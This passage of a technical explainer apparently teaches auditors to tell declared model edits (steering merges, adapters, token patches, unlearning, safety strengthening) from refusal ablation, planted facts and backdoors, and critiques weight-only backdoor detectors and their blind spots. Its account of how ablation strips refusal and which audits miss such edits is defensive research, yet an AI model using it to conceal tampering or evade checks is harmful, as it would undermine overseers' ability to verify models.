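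A full ablation removes only what the matrix already writes along r, so its singular value ‖Wᵀr‖ cannot exceed the largest singular value of W. A fact edit has no such limit, because it must add enough to change the model's answer. Youssef and colleagues measured how far a ROME edit dominates the matrix that contains it. They split the edited matrix, rather than its difference from the original, into rank-one pieces and compared the rows of the strongest piece with the rows of the update. The cosine similarity was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, so the planted fact had become the strongest component of the matrix. It was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the second to fourth pieces matched the update better than the first. A very large edit therefore suggests a planted fact, but in newer models a planted fact need not be the strongest component of the edited matrix.

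### Two edits that E1 cannot separate

The 2×2 example from the previous section shows how little E1 reveals. The matrix W had rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and removing r = (0.6, 0.8) gave a weight difference with the single singular value √2.08 ≈ 1.44. Now take a different edit of the same W with the same column direction and the same singular value, but with the row direction (1, 0):

ΔW = 1.44 × [[0.6, 0], [0.8, 0]] ≈ [[0.87, 0], [1.15, 0]]

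ROME would produce this edit for the key (1, 0) if C were the identity matrix. The edit changes the output for that key from (2, 0) to about (2.87, 1.15).

Both edits have an E1 of 1, have the same size, and push the output along the same line, so an auditor who looked only at singular values and column directions would find no difference between them. However, the ablation stops W from writing along r for any input. The other edit does not change the output for the input (0, 1), and for the input (1, 0) it raises the output along r from 1.2 to 2.64.

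### A test on the row

An ablation's row comes from the reference weights, whereas a fact edit's row comes from an input.

Let u be the top column direction of ΔW. The auditor computes two rows, uᵀΔW and uᵀW, and takes the cosine similarity between them. For an ablation of strength λ, u is r or −r, and the formula from the previous section gives

uᵀΔW = −λ uᵀW

The cosine is exactly −1 at any strength. Flipping the sign of u flips both rows, so the arbitrary sign of singular vectors doesn't affect the cosine.

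In the example, uᵀW is (1.2, 0.8). The ablation has uᵀΔW = (−1.2, −0.8), so the cosine between uᵀW and uᵀΔW is −1. The planted edit has uᵀΔW = (1.44, 0), so the cosine is +0.83. This value is large because any two directions in a plane are likely to be fairly close to parallel or opposite. In a real matrix with thousands of inputs, unrelated rows would give a cosine near zero.

A real fact edit does not have to score zero, though. Its column contains −Wk, so the edit removes part of what the matrix used to write for that key, which is a little like an ablation. Suppose W has random entries and four times as many inputs as outputs, C is the identity, and the new value is as long as the old one but points in an unrelated direction. The cosine is then roughly −0.33, or −0.45 if the editor only deletes the old value. Trained matrices are not random, so these figures are only a guide, but they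 suggest that an auditor should treat a cosine close to −1, rather than any clearly negative value, as the sign of a projection.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) published a version of this test in *Cleave*, as part of an audit designed to catch the attack on safety training that most of the paper concerns. They reverse the sign of the cosine and count negative results as zero, so a projection scores 1 at any strength and the planted edit in the example scores 0. They state that updates from adapters, supervised fine-tuning and preference training score close to 0. They don't list fact edits, so the expectation that those also score close to 0 is based on the algebra.

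The audit multiplies this score by the concentration of ΔW, so a matrix stands out only if it has both a concentrated change and a matching row. It also checks whether the attention and MLP matrices of the same layer share a column direction. In mixture-of-experts models, it joins the weight differences of all the experts in a layer into one wide matrix. An ablation with a shared direction puts nearly all of that matrix's energy into its strongest components. Independent updates to N experts put only about 2/N of the energy into the top two components, which is 3% for 64 experts.

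Huang and colleagues score five middle layers and report the median, which filters out anomalies confined to one layer. It would also filter out a ROME edit, because ROME changes only one layer. A low score on this audit is therefore no evidence that a checkpoint is free of planted facts.

### Where the test weakens

Rounding hardly affects the result because the error spreads over all the column directions. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, only about 1/64 of the error falls along u.

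Higher-rank ablations are harder to judge. If an editor removes several directions at full strength, the relation uᵀΔW = −uᵀW still holds exactly for each column direction u of ΔW, so the auditor can test each component in turn. The relation generally stops being exact if the editor removes the directions at different strengths.

Restoring the row lengths also weakens the match. In the 2×2 example, the norm-preserving version of the ablation gives a cosine of −0.75 instead of −1. In a large model whose row lengths vary by about a fifth and whose rows are nearly orthogonal, it would be roughly −0.93. Huang and colleagues add a separate check for this variant. Completely removing a direction reduces the matrix's smallest singular value to zero, and rescaling the rows does not change that. The norm-preserving matrix in the example has rows (1.6, −1.2) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first is −2 times the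 second, so the smallest singular value is 0, whereas in the original W it was 1. Unlike the row test, this check requires the direction to be completely removed.

A failed test does not rule out Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, because the test does not apply to it. Failure is not evidence of a planted fact either, since most ordinary adapters would also fail.

A passed test shows that somebody projected a direction out of the matrix, but not which direction. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), for example, describes ablating a "false refusal" vector so that a model stops treating harmless questions, such as how to cut the head off a fish, as dangerous. The method first removes from that vector some or all of the part it shares with the true refusal direction, so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. If this edit were written into the weights as a projection, it would score exactly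 the same as an abliteration, and so would an edit that removed a direction for some other trait. Identifying the direction requires prompts and a running model.

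## Steering merges, adapters, token patches and other small declared changes

Developers who want a model to be briefer, more truthful or less likely to slip into another language often change a few vectors or thin matrices instead of retraining the whole model. Many publish the result with a page explaining its purpose. These edits appear differently in ΔW, but most share at least one feature with an ablation, a planted fact or a backdoor.

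### Steering merges

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering the residual stream while the model runs. The simplest version adds one fixed vector b to the stream at a chosen layer, for every token. A developer can make this change permanent without editing any weight matrix. Many architectures allow the attention and MLP output matrices to have a bias, a constant vector added to the matrix's output, so that a matrix W with input t writes Wt + b instead of Wt. Storing the steering vector as this bias has exactly the same effect as adding it at that point at runtime.

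In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a team trained a classifier on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. They then shifted the output of the 48 most accurate heads towards the average for true answers. Since a fixed matrix carries each head's output into the stream, the shifts within one layer add up to a single vector:

b = α Σ Q σθ

The sum runs over the chosen heads in the layer. For each head, θ is the direction from false to true answers, σ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and Q is the matrix that carries the head's output into the residual stream. The strength of the edit is α. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for true and informative answers rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. The model's loss on ordinary web text also rose, from 2.16 to 2.48, so it predicted that text somewhat less well.

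The Hugging Face user likenneth published *honest llama2 chat 7B*, a Llama-2 7B model with this shift built in, and presents it as hallucinating less. Justin Ji released later versions, including jujipotle's *honest llama 7B*. In the project's notes, *honest llama*, he cautions that the built-in models do not exactly match the original method because the stored bias acts on every token. To stay closer to the original, he advises applying the bias only to tokens after the prompt.

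This kind of merge leaves ΔW at zero in every matrix, and the whole change is one vector per layer. E1 is useless because it is 1 for any vector treated as a one-column matrix. Llama's standard design has no bias on these matrices, so the reference model has no tensor to subtract from the new one. A script that loops over the reference model's tensors would therefore report that the two models are identical. Comparing the lists of tensor names first avoids this mistake.

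The missing bias can also lead to custom code. The *honest_llama2_chat_7B* repository includes its own version of the Llama modelling code, probably because the standard one had no place for the extra term. The loading instructions ask users to let code from the repository run on their computers. Comparing weights does not check that code, so an auditor has to read it separately.

A few trained vectors can greatly change a model's performance. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for the end of each layer and left every original weight unchanged. Each vector is equivalent to a bias on the MLP down-projection, because the MLP is the last part of a layer to write to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B needs only about 131,000 trained numbers. On the GSM8K school math problems, the accuracy of its instruction-trained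 version rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as after full retraining. The pretrained version rose from 1.1% to 70.4%, but some of that gain may come from learning the required answer format, since the scoring counted only answers in a marked box.

#### Why a matrix can only approximate the vector

A developer might try to avoid the extra tensor by adding the rank-one matrix b qᵀ to W, so that the layer outputs Wt + b(qᵀt). This matches the bias only if qᵀt equals 1 for every input t, which is generally impossible. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first two require q = (1, 1), but then qᵀt is 2 for the third. The least-squares solution is q = (2/3, 2/3), which adds two thirds of b for the first two inputs and four thirds of b for the third.

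The least-squares row is C⁻¹m, where m is the average input and C describes the usual inputs. ROME uses the same formula with a subject's key in place of m, so an approximated steering vector looks like a fact edit whose subject is the average token. Its E1 is 1, but its row has no special relation to W's original output along b, so it would usually fail the row test for an ablation.

#### Amplifying a direction

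Developers can fold some kinds of steering into the matrices exactly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, strengthened a direction d that separates brief replies from long ones by changing each output matrix to

W′ = W + a d dᵀW

The difference, a d dᵀW, has rank one and an E1 of 1. It is an ablation with the sign reversed, so the cosine in the row test is +1 instead of −1, and it would score zero on the audit by Huang and colleagues. Amplification scales whatever the matrix already writes along d, so it cannot create a behaviour the model lacks. Across five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, amplification shortened the average reply from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens when the models were prompted for a brief answer.

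Glass and colleagues also ablated refusal in the same five models and then fine-tuned all the weights on OpenOrca, an ordinary set of instructions and replies of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. On average, the models refused 90% of harmful requests at first, 6% after the ablation and 61% after the fine-tuning. SOLAR 10.7B returned to its original refusal rate. Yet the training restored only 0.4% of the component that the ablations had removed, and never more than 0.8%, so the models were refusing in a different way.

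An auditor may therefore find the trace of an ablation in a model that refuses normally, and the model's latest distributor may not know about the edit. Full fine-tuning adds changes in many directions, so E1 may drop even though the trace is intact. An auditor who knows d can still detect the trace from the length of dᵀW, which Glass and colleagues measured. Another round of training, using human preference data, left the refusal rate at 7%. The two rounds used different data and settings, so their results do not show which training method undoes ablation more readily.

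#### Steering that no output matrix can hold

Some trained steering applies a small matrix A to the whole stream after each layer. If the layer receives x and its MLP writes Wt, the stream x + Wt becomes

x + Wt + Ax + AWt

The developer can merge the last term by setting ΔW = AW, whose rank is at most the rank of A. The term Ax does not pass through W, so a change to W generally can't reproduce it. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that training the MLP's output matrix leaves x fixed, while steering after the layer changes both x and Wt, so each method can do things the other cannot. Ablation avoids the problem because x no longer has a component along r to correct.

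On average, this kind of steering came within 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% of the parameters. A distributor who wants to release the exact method has to ship extra tensors and code. If the distributor merges only the part that fits into W, the auditor sees a low-rank ΔW that does not describe the full method.

### Merged adapters

An adapter, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it. One, B, has r columns, and the other, A, has r rows. Merging them gives

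ΔW = s B A

where s is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is at most r because every output of BA is a mixture of B's r columns. Sinii and colleagues used r = 4 as one of their comparisons. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that means training 32,768 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

A merged adapter's rank can trigger an alarm regardless of what the adapter learned. E1 is at least 1/r for an adapter of rank r, so an adapter of rank one or two always reaches the 0.5 threshold that Hurtado tested, apart from rounding error. At rank 16, E1 could fall anywhere between 0.06 and 1.

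The developer chooses which matrices receive an adapter, and many adapters also change matrices that read from the residual stream, such as the attention query and value projections. Refusal ablation does not change these matrices, so an auditor who compares only the two output matrices would miss the adapter's changes to them.

AIM Intelligence's *RepBend_Llama3_8B_LoRA* is an adapter published separately for Llama 3 8B. The name refers to Representation Bending, which *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) lists among methods for making models safer. Adapters can equally carry attacks. Zhong and Raghunathan tested five published models that other researchers had backdoored by low-rank fine-tuning. The bound on rank is the same in both cases and does not indicate anything about the training data.

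When an adapter is published separately, an auditor can read A and B directly and knows r without subtracting any weights. After a merge, the auditor has to recover the product from ΔW and cannot recover A and B individually, because many pairs of thin matrices have the same product.

### Weight arithmetic and model merges

Developers can also add, subtract or scale weight differences. *WAQS* (2026) describes one such method, task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the pretrained weights. Adding it to a model strengthens the effects of the fine-tuning, and subtracting it suppresses them.

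Steering by weight arithmetic can start from two adapters trained on opposite behaviours:

ΔW = k (B₁A₁ − B₂A₂)

Subtracting one adapter from the other should cancel what they have in common. Suppose that, for the same input, an adapter trained on brief replies pushes the output by (1, 1) and one trained on long replies pushes it by (1, −1). Both learned the first coordinate, perhaps because their training texts shared a format. The difference is (0, 2), which keeps only the contrast. The columns of ΔW are linear combinations of the columns of B₁ and B₂, so its rank is at most 2r. Two rank-16 adapters can therefore give a rank of 32, and an auditor who finds a rank above the declared adapter's r should check whether the developer combined two adapters.

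A linear merge combines several fine-tuned models. If each started from W and differs from it by ΔWᵢ, the merged model has

ΔW = c₁ΔW₁ + c₂ΔW₂ + …

with weights c chosen by the person merging. The ranks add up at most, so three adapters of rank 16 give a rank of no more than 48. If even one ingredient had full retraining, the sum can reach the full size of the matrix.

Merging can still concentrate the change in one direction. For example, the differences of four models might each have two pieces, one with singular value 1 that all four share and one with singular value 2 that is unique to the model, with all the pieces mutually perpendicular. In a single model the unique piece dominates and E1 is 4/5. In the average of the four, the common piece stays at 1 while each unique piece shrinks to 0.5. E1 is then 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5, and the strongest direction is the one the four models share.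 Something all the merged models learned, such as following instructions, can therefore stand out more after merging.

The same averaging would weaken a backdoor that came from one of the four models, but the backdoor may still work. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite earlier work in which merging in unsafe models made the result unsafe unless the person merging explicitly took safety into account. The distributor might not know about the problem, so an honest list of the merged models doesn't rule out a hidden function.

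Zhong and Raghunathan cite a useful merge by Cao and colleagues (2025), who took the weight change that instruction training had made in one model and added it to another model of the same architecture that had not had such training. They did this so that the second model could follow instructions without further training. The reference model that matches this declaration is the second model's original weights. Subtracting them from the merged weights leaves the borrowed instruction training as ΔW. Subtracting the instruction-trained model would instead leave the difference between the two pretrained models.

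### Token patches

The embedding matrix has a counterpart at the end of the model, the output matrix, which holds one vector per token, used to score that token as the next word. Model files store both matrices with one row per token.

A single-token patch changes one of these rows. If e is a column with a 1 in the token's position and zeros elsewhere, and the row changes from w to w′, then

ΔW = e (w′ − w)ᵀ

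A one-token patch has rank one and an E1 of 1, like an ablation, but it changes only one row, whereas an ablation changes nearly every entry. In a Qwen3 model, that is one row out of about 151,600, one for each token in the vocabulary. An audit that reads only the attention and MLP output matrices would not detect it.

A change to an embedding row has no effect until its token appears in the text, and then it can affect everything that follows. A change to an output row can act in any text, but directly alters the score of only one token. The embedding patch is therefore more like a backdoor with the token as its trigger, particularly if the token is rare. It can also have an ordinary purpose, such as repairing a token that hardly occurred in training. Some models use the same matrix for embedding and output, so one patch changes both how the model reads a token and how readily it writes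 it.

Developers sometimes add new tokens, for example to mark padding. The candidate's matrices then have more rows than the reference model's, so direct subtraction fails. The auditor can subtract the shared rows and inspect the new ones separately.

#### Smoothie-Qwen

A larger token edit addresses Qwen models that drift into Chinese. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothie-Qwen*, multiply the output rows of Chinese tokens by a factor S below 1, which normally lowers their scores. Some tokens are fragments of characters, and these receive a risk value ρ between 0 and 1, according to how often they form Chinese characters when combined with other tokens. The factor is

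S = 1 − (1 − m) log(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / log k

where m is the lowest factor allowed and k controls how quickly suppression rises with risk. With m = 0.5 and k = 10, a complete Chinese character (ρ = 1) has its row halved, and a fragment with ρ = 0.12 keeps 84% of its row. (This ρ is unrelated to the activation gap ratio.)

dnotitia's *Smoothie Qwen*, the model page for a version of Qwen3 8B, declares these settings, the base model and the number of tokens changed, which is 27,564. That is about 18% of the vocabulary. All the other rows of the output matrix should have a difference of exactly zero. The changed rows are also easy to verify, because halving a number in a floating-point format normally causes no rounding error. Each row for a complete Chinese character should be exactly half the reference row.

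The edit is sparse but can still have high rank, because each changed row can add a new direction, up to the width of the residual stream (4,096 in Qwen3 8B). E1 depends on how much the original rows for Chinese tokens have in common, since the edit subtracts a fraction of those rows.

This edit should also come close to passing the row test for an ablation if an auditor applies the test to the output matrix. Multiplying a row by S removes a fraction 1 − S of the matrix's original output for that token, so the edit is a partial ablation along a token's position in the vocabulary instead of a direction in the residual stream. If every changed row had the same factor, the cosine would be exactly −1. An auditor can identify this as a token edit from the zero rows.

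Ji and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 coding model on 1,000 Korean prompts that asked for the Chinese translation of a Korean word. After the edit, the score for suppressing Chinese rose from 0.19 to 0.95, and accuracy on Korean exam questions barely changed. This gain should be interpreted with care because the prompts asked for Chinese. In free-form Korean answers, where Chinese would have been unwanted, the score was already 0.99 or higher before the edit. When a user asked for the numbers one to three in Chinese, the edited model left out the Chinese characters and gave only their pronunciation. An edit can match its declaration exactly and still have a side effect that its stated purpose doesn't mention.

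### Safety strengthening

Abu Shairah and colleagues invert abliteration. They calculate a refusal direction r from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and then add it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

ΔW = α r w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength. ΔW has rank one, and its column is the same in every matrix, as in an ablation. An auditor who independently computes the refusal direction and finds that it matches this column cannot tell from the match alone whether the edit strengthened or weakened refusal.

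The row does differ. In the earlier example, W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so w̄ = (1, 0.5). With r = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, the edit is

ΔW = [[0.6, 0.3], [0.8, 0.4]]

Its cosine in the row test is +0.99, compared with −1 for the ablation. It is this high only because (0.6, 0.8) lies close to (1, 1), the direction that averages a matrix's rows. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, a refusal direction usually has little overlap with the averaging direction, so the cosine would probably be near zero.

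The product w̄ᵀt is the average of the coordinates of Wt, so the edit pushes towards refusal when that average is positive and away from refusal when it is negative. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the push is in the right direction for an average input, and their results are consistent with this. Yi 6B refused 99.5% of harmful requests after the edit, up from 81.3%, and scores on six general benchmarks changed little on average. The edit did more harm to the smallest models. For example, Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 91.4% of harmless requests, down from 98.6%. The method also restored refusals in the Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety.

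*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) applies the idea to models that lost some of their safety during specialised training. One experiment put a refusal direction into the attention and MLP output matrices of a single layer of a Llama-2 7B model trained on medical data. Success for GCG, an attack that adds optimised text to a request, fell from 31 to 4, but the score on one other attack measure worsened slightly, from 1.4 to 2.8. Because the edit changes only two matrices in one layer, it looks more like a fact edit than a whole-model ablation, although the fact-editing method ROME changes only an MLP matrix.

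### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge or abilities. Its ΔW has no fixed limit on rank unless the developer uses an adapter, but there are good reasons to expect a concentrated change.

Many unlearning methods train a model to respond the same way to many different inputs. RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge, moves the model's activations on the chosen topics towards a fixed vector. The training updates then tend to share a column, for the same reason that repeated "I'm sorry" openings align the updates in refusal training. To protect the model's other knowledge, developers often keep the edit small and local by restricting training to a few layers or penalising changes on unrelated text.

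Zhong and Raghunathan found evidence of such concentration in Zephyr-RMU, a model that had unlearned hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. Steering along directions from ΔW recovered 77% of its original performance on the biology part of a hazardous-knowledge test and 39% on the cybersecurity part. Evidently, much of the knowledge was still in the model, blocked by a limited number of directions. A model trained to forget Harry Potter resisted the same treatment. It had been fine-tuned on altered facts, which Zhong and Raghunathan suggest changed its knowledge more deeply. Unlearning therefore does not always leave a concentrated weight difference.

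Of the declared edits, unlearning most resembles a backdoor in that the model behaves normally until the text reaches a certain topic, then changes its behavior, sometimes writing nonsense. The edit's row directions respond to that topic as a backdoor's would to its trigger. Only the declaration and tests on that topic can show that the trigger is, say, virology and that the model fails harmlessly.

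Task arithmetic is another unlearning method. A developer fine-tunes a model on unwanted behaviour and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. The edit has the same rank and directions as the unwanted fine-tuning, with the opposite sign.

The following table gives the rank limits before rounding error, where r is the rank of an adapter.

| Change | Highest rank of ΔW | Where it appears | Sparsity | Malicious edit it most resembles |
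|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering merge, fixed vector | 0 in the matrices; the change is a vector | A bias on an output matrix, often a new tensor | Original matrices unchanged | A concealed constant push on every reply |
| Steering merge, amplified direction | 1 | Attention and MLP output matrices, sometimes the embedding | Dense in each changed matrix | An undeclared ablation with the sign reversed |
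| Difference of two adapters | 2r | The matrices that either adapter covered | Dense in each changed matrix | A backdoor trained as an adapter |
| Merged adapter | r | The matrices the developer chose | Dense in each changed matrix | A backdoor trained as an adapter |
| Linear merge of fine-tunes | Sum of the ingredients' ranks, up to the matrix size | Every matrix that an ingredient changed | Usually dense | A backdoor inherited from one ingredient |
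| Single-token patch | 1 | Embedding or output matrix | One row | A one-token trigger, if in the embedding |
| Rescaling many tokens | Number of tokens, up to the stream width | Output matrix | Only the rows of the chosen tokens; 18% in Smoothie-Qwen | Concealed suppression of chosen words |
| Safety strengthening | 1 | Output matrices in one layer or all, sometimes the embedding | Dense in each changed matrix | Abliteration |
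| Unlearning by training | The matrix size, though often concentrated | Often a few layers | Dense in each changed matrix | A backdoor that responds to a topic |

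## What weight-only detectors measure and what they were tested on

A declared edit and a malicious one can leave the same kind of weight difference, so an auditor needs a detector that can distinguish them. Researchers have published several weight-only detectors, some with perfect scores. Each score comes from comparing tampered models with a set of clean ones, so it applies to declared edits only if the clean set includes some.

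### Monitoring the directions in ΔW

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, is based on the premise that the strongest column directions of ΔW, along which fine-tuning shifts the residual stream most, correspond to behaviour the model learned in that training.

WeightWatch uses the weights to choose which directions to monitor, but it has to run the model to measure them. It takes the 20 strongest column directions from the attention output projection and 20 from the MLP down-projection in every layer except the last three, which it skips for numerical stability. This gives 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions in Llama-2 7B. The auditor then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the residual stream, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. WeightWatch flags any input that produces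 a cosine similarity outside the recorded range.

The probability of a false alarm has an upper bound. Suppose the auditor has recorded n − 1 ordinary conversations and another one arrives from the same source. Along any one direction, the new conversation is equally likely to hold any rank among the n, so it sets a new maximum or minimum, and raises a false alarm, with probability 2/n. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this is about 5% for each kind of token. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because a conversation that is unusual along one direction is often unusual along others too.

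Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor in Llama-2 7B, in which a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions the first time they appeared, but their table shows only 67% for a model with three alternative triggers. They attribute this to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges may already have included the triggers' effect. When they repeated the experiment with rarer words, the figure rose only to 70%, so common words explain little of the shortfall.

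These false-positive rates measure how often WeightWatch flags ordinary conversations with a tampered model. They do not measure how often it mistakes ordinary models for tampered ones, because it does not classify whole checkpoints.

The unlearning experiments are more relevant to declared edits. WeightWatch flagged 36% of completions on the removed topics in Zephyr-RMU, 91% in the model trained to forget Harry Potter, and 95% in Circuit Breaker, a model trained to disrupt its own harmful outputs. It flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary conversations. The developers of all three models had already published the changes that WeightWatch flagged. WeightWatch detects behaviour that is new relative to the reference model, whether or not anyone declared it.

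Zhong and Raghunathan also had a language model describe the texts that scored highest and lowest along each direction in three ordinary instruction-tuned releases. About 5% of the descriptions for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B mentioned refusals, as did 1.6% of those for OLMo 7B. Developers' own safety training also produces refusal-related directions in ΔW, so finding one is not evidence of ablation.

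In a plain refusal ablation, the top column direction of the weight difference is the refusal direction r. An auditor who extracts r learns what changed, but learns almost nothing by monitoring the ablated model along it. If the editor orthogonalised everything that writes to the residual stream, the cosine with r is zero at every token, so no input can fall outside the monitor's range. The difference has rank one, so the other 19 directions extracted from each matrix come from rounding error, and monitoring them can only add false alarms.

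The direction is also the same whether the uploader named the model "abliterated" or kept the edit secret. Zhong and Raghunathan used an abliterated Gemma model only to write compliant replies for training their backdoored models, and their list of tested models includes no abliterated ones.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that gives a verdict on each file without running the model. It computes five statistics on an adapter's changes to each of four attention matrices in one late layer (the query, key, value and output projections), which gives 20 numbers per adapter.

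The table shows the five statistics and the values that a plain refusal ablation would produce. Such an ablation can take the form of a rank-one adapter with column r and row −rᵀW.

| Statistic | Definition | Ablation: output projection | Ablation: query, key and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | σ₁ | ‖Wᵀr‖ | 0 |
| Size | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | ‖Wᵀr‖ | 0 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 1 | 0 |
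| Entropy | −Σ p log p, where each p is one singular value's share of their sum | 0 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | How heavy the tails of the entries are; 3 for a normal distribution | About 9 | Undefined |

The concentration statistic resembles E1 but does not square the singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has an E1 of 0.9, a concentration of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.56. An adapter with 16 equally strong components has a concentration of 0.0625 and an entropy of 2.77. (The concentration of an unchanged matrix comes out as 0 because the formula includes a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

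The kurtosis is 9 if the entries of the column and the row each follow a normal distribution, because every entry of ΔW is then a product of two such numbers and the kurtosis of the product is 3 × 3. Summing 16 equally strong components of this kind lowers it to about 3.4. For a single component, a refusal direction with a few very large coordinates would raise the kurtosis above 9.

#### The adapters behind the perfect score

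Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. For each one they made 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, all of rank 16. The benign adapters came from eight public datasets, with 50 adapters for each:

- Alpaca and Dolly, which contain instructions and replies
- GSM8K, school math problems
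- ARC-Challenge, science questions
- SQuAD-v2 and Natural Questions, question answering
- HumanEval, programming tasks
- SST-2, the sentiment of film reviews

Half of the poisoned adapters reacted to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of each adapter's training data.

The detector is a logistic regression. It standardises each of the 20 numbers by subtracting the calibration average and dividing by the standard deviation, multiplies the results by learned weights, adds them up, and labels the adapter poisoned if the total is large enough. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters for each model, and the detectors classified all 300 correctly.

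None of the benign adapters is a refusal edit, a steering merge or a single-fact correction. The test adapters also closely resemble the calibration adapters. The benign ones used different random seeds but came from four of the same eight datasets, and the poisoned ones used the same two triggers. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector works on new training runs of familiar kinds. Even for those kinds, zero errors on 50 benign adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

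#### Where a refusal edit would fall

No adapter in the calibration set could have produced the values in the table. A nonzero rank-16 update has a concentration of at least 0.0625. An ablation's concentration is above the usual values in one projection and below that minimum in the other three.

The detector adds these contributions, which can have opposite signs. Suppose, for illustration, that the calibration adapters had an average concentration of 0.2 in every projection, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ablation's standardised concentration is then (1 − 0.2)/0.05 = 16 in the output projection and −4 in each of the other three. If every projection has a weight of 1, the total is 16 − 12 = 4, which counts towards "poisoned". If the value projection instead has a weight of 3, the total is 16 − 4 − 4 − 12 = −4, which counts towards "benign".

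Nobody can predict the verdict without running the detector, partly because it relies on different projections in different models. In Qwen, it relied most on the value projection, which an ablation leaves unchanged, while in Llama it relied on the other three. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that the same statistic can point in opposite directions in different models. The software might also return an error because the kurtosis is undefined.

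The verdict would not depend on the purpose of the edit. Amplifying a direction is ablation with the sign reversed, and all five statistics are the same for a matrix and its negative, so amplifying and ablating a direction at equal strength give the same 20 numbers.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues separately checked the content of the edits by comparing the strongest column direction of the output projection with the vectors that Llama uses to score tokens. They looked for words such as "HACK", which the poisoned adapters had learned to write. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the highest-ranked such token was about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20. This check can therefore reveal a strong, simple payload but often misses a weak one.

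### Norms and four clean adapters

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a security filter, which labels prompts as benign or as injections (attempts to hijack an AI application). Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones was enough to plant a backdoor. The adapter then labelled every test injection benign if the prompt began with a particular technical citation, while its accuracy on normal prompts stayed at about 95%.

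Lelle looked for signs of poisoning in the size of the weight changes. For each of the 196 matrices an adapter changed, Lelle divided the size of ΔW by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical change per entry, and then took the standard deviation across the matrices. This ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) in the four clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 in the 30 poisoned ones, so the two groups did not overlap.

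If poisoning had no effect, the four clean adapters would have only a 1 in 46,376 chance of being the lowest of the 34, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The gap between the clean and poisoned adapters is narrow, though. Lelle describes it as roughly ten times the spread among the clean adapters, but it is about a third of that spread based on the published ranges.

The threshold is also fragile, because Lelle set it at the highest of the four clean values. A fifth clean adapter made in the same way would exceed it with probability 1/5, by the counting argument that Zhong and Raghunathan use for their ranges. The four clean adapters represent a very narrow class, since they were all trained on the same task and data at the same rank and differed only in random seed.

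Repeating the experiment on other models weakened the result. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC of Lelle's statistic fell from 1 to 0.65. The random seed affected the weights more than the poison did. On Llama 3.2 1B the AUC fell to 0.56, although a related statistic, the average change per entry, perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from, and each would produce that ordering by chance 1 time in 20.

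#### Disagreement about concentration

The two adapter studies had different results on whether a backdoor concentrates the weight change. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' study, averaged over the four projections, the concentration statistic alone had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, and the size of the update had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. In Lelle's study of the 1.5B model, size measures did best, and the measures labelled as spectral concentration reached only 0.52 to 0.64.

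Lelle concludes that the backdoor does not appear as a dominant direction. That conclusion is too strong, because the entropy of the MLP updates, which also measures concentration, had an AUC of 0.92. The payload may explain why the results differ from those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose poisoned adapters learned to write something entirely new, while Lelle's learned to give a familiar label at the wrong time. Whatever the reason, high concentration is not a dependable sign of a backdoor, even among adapters.

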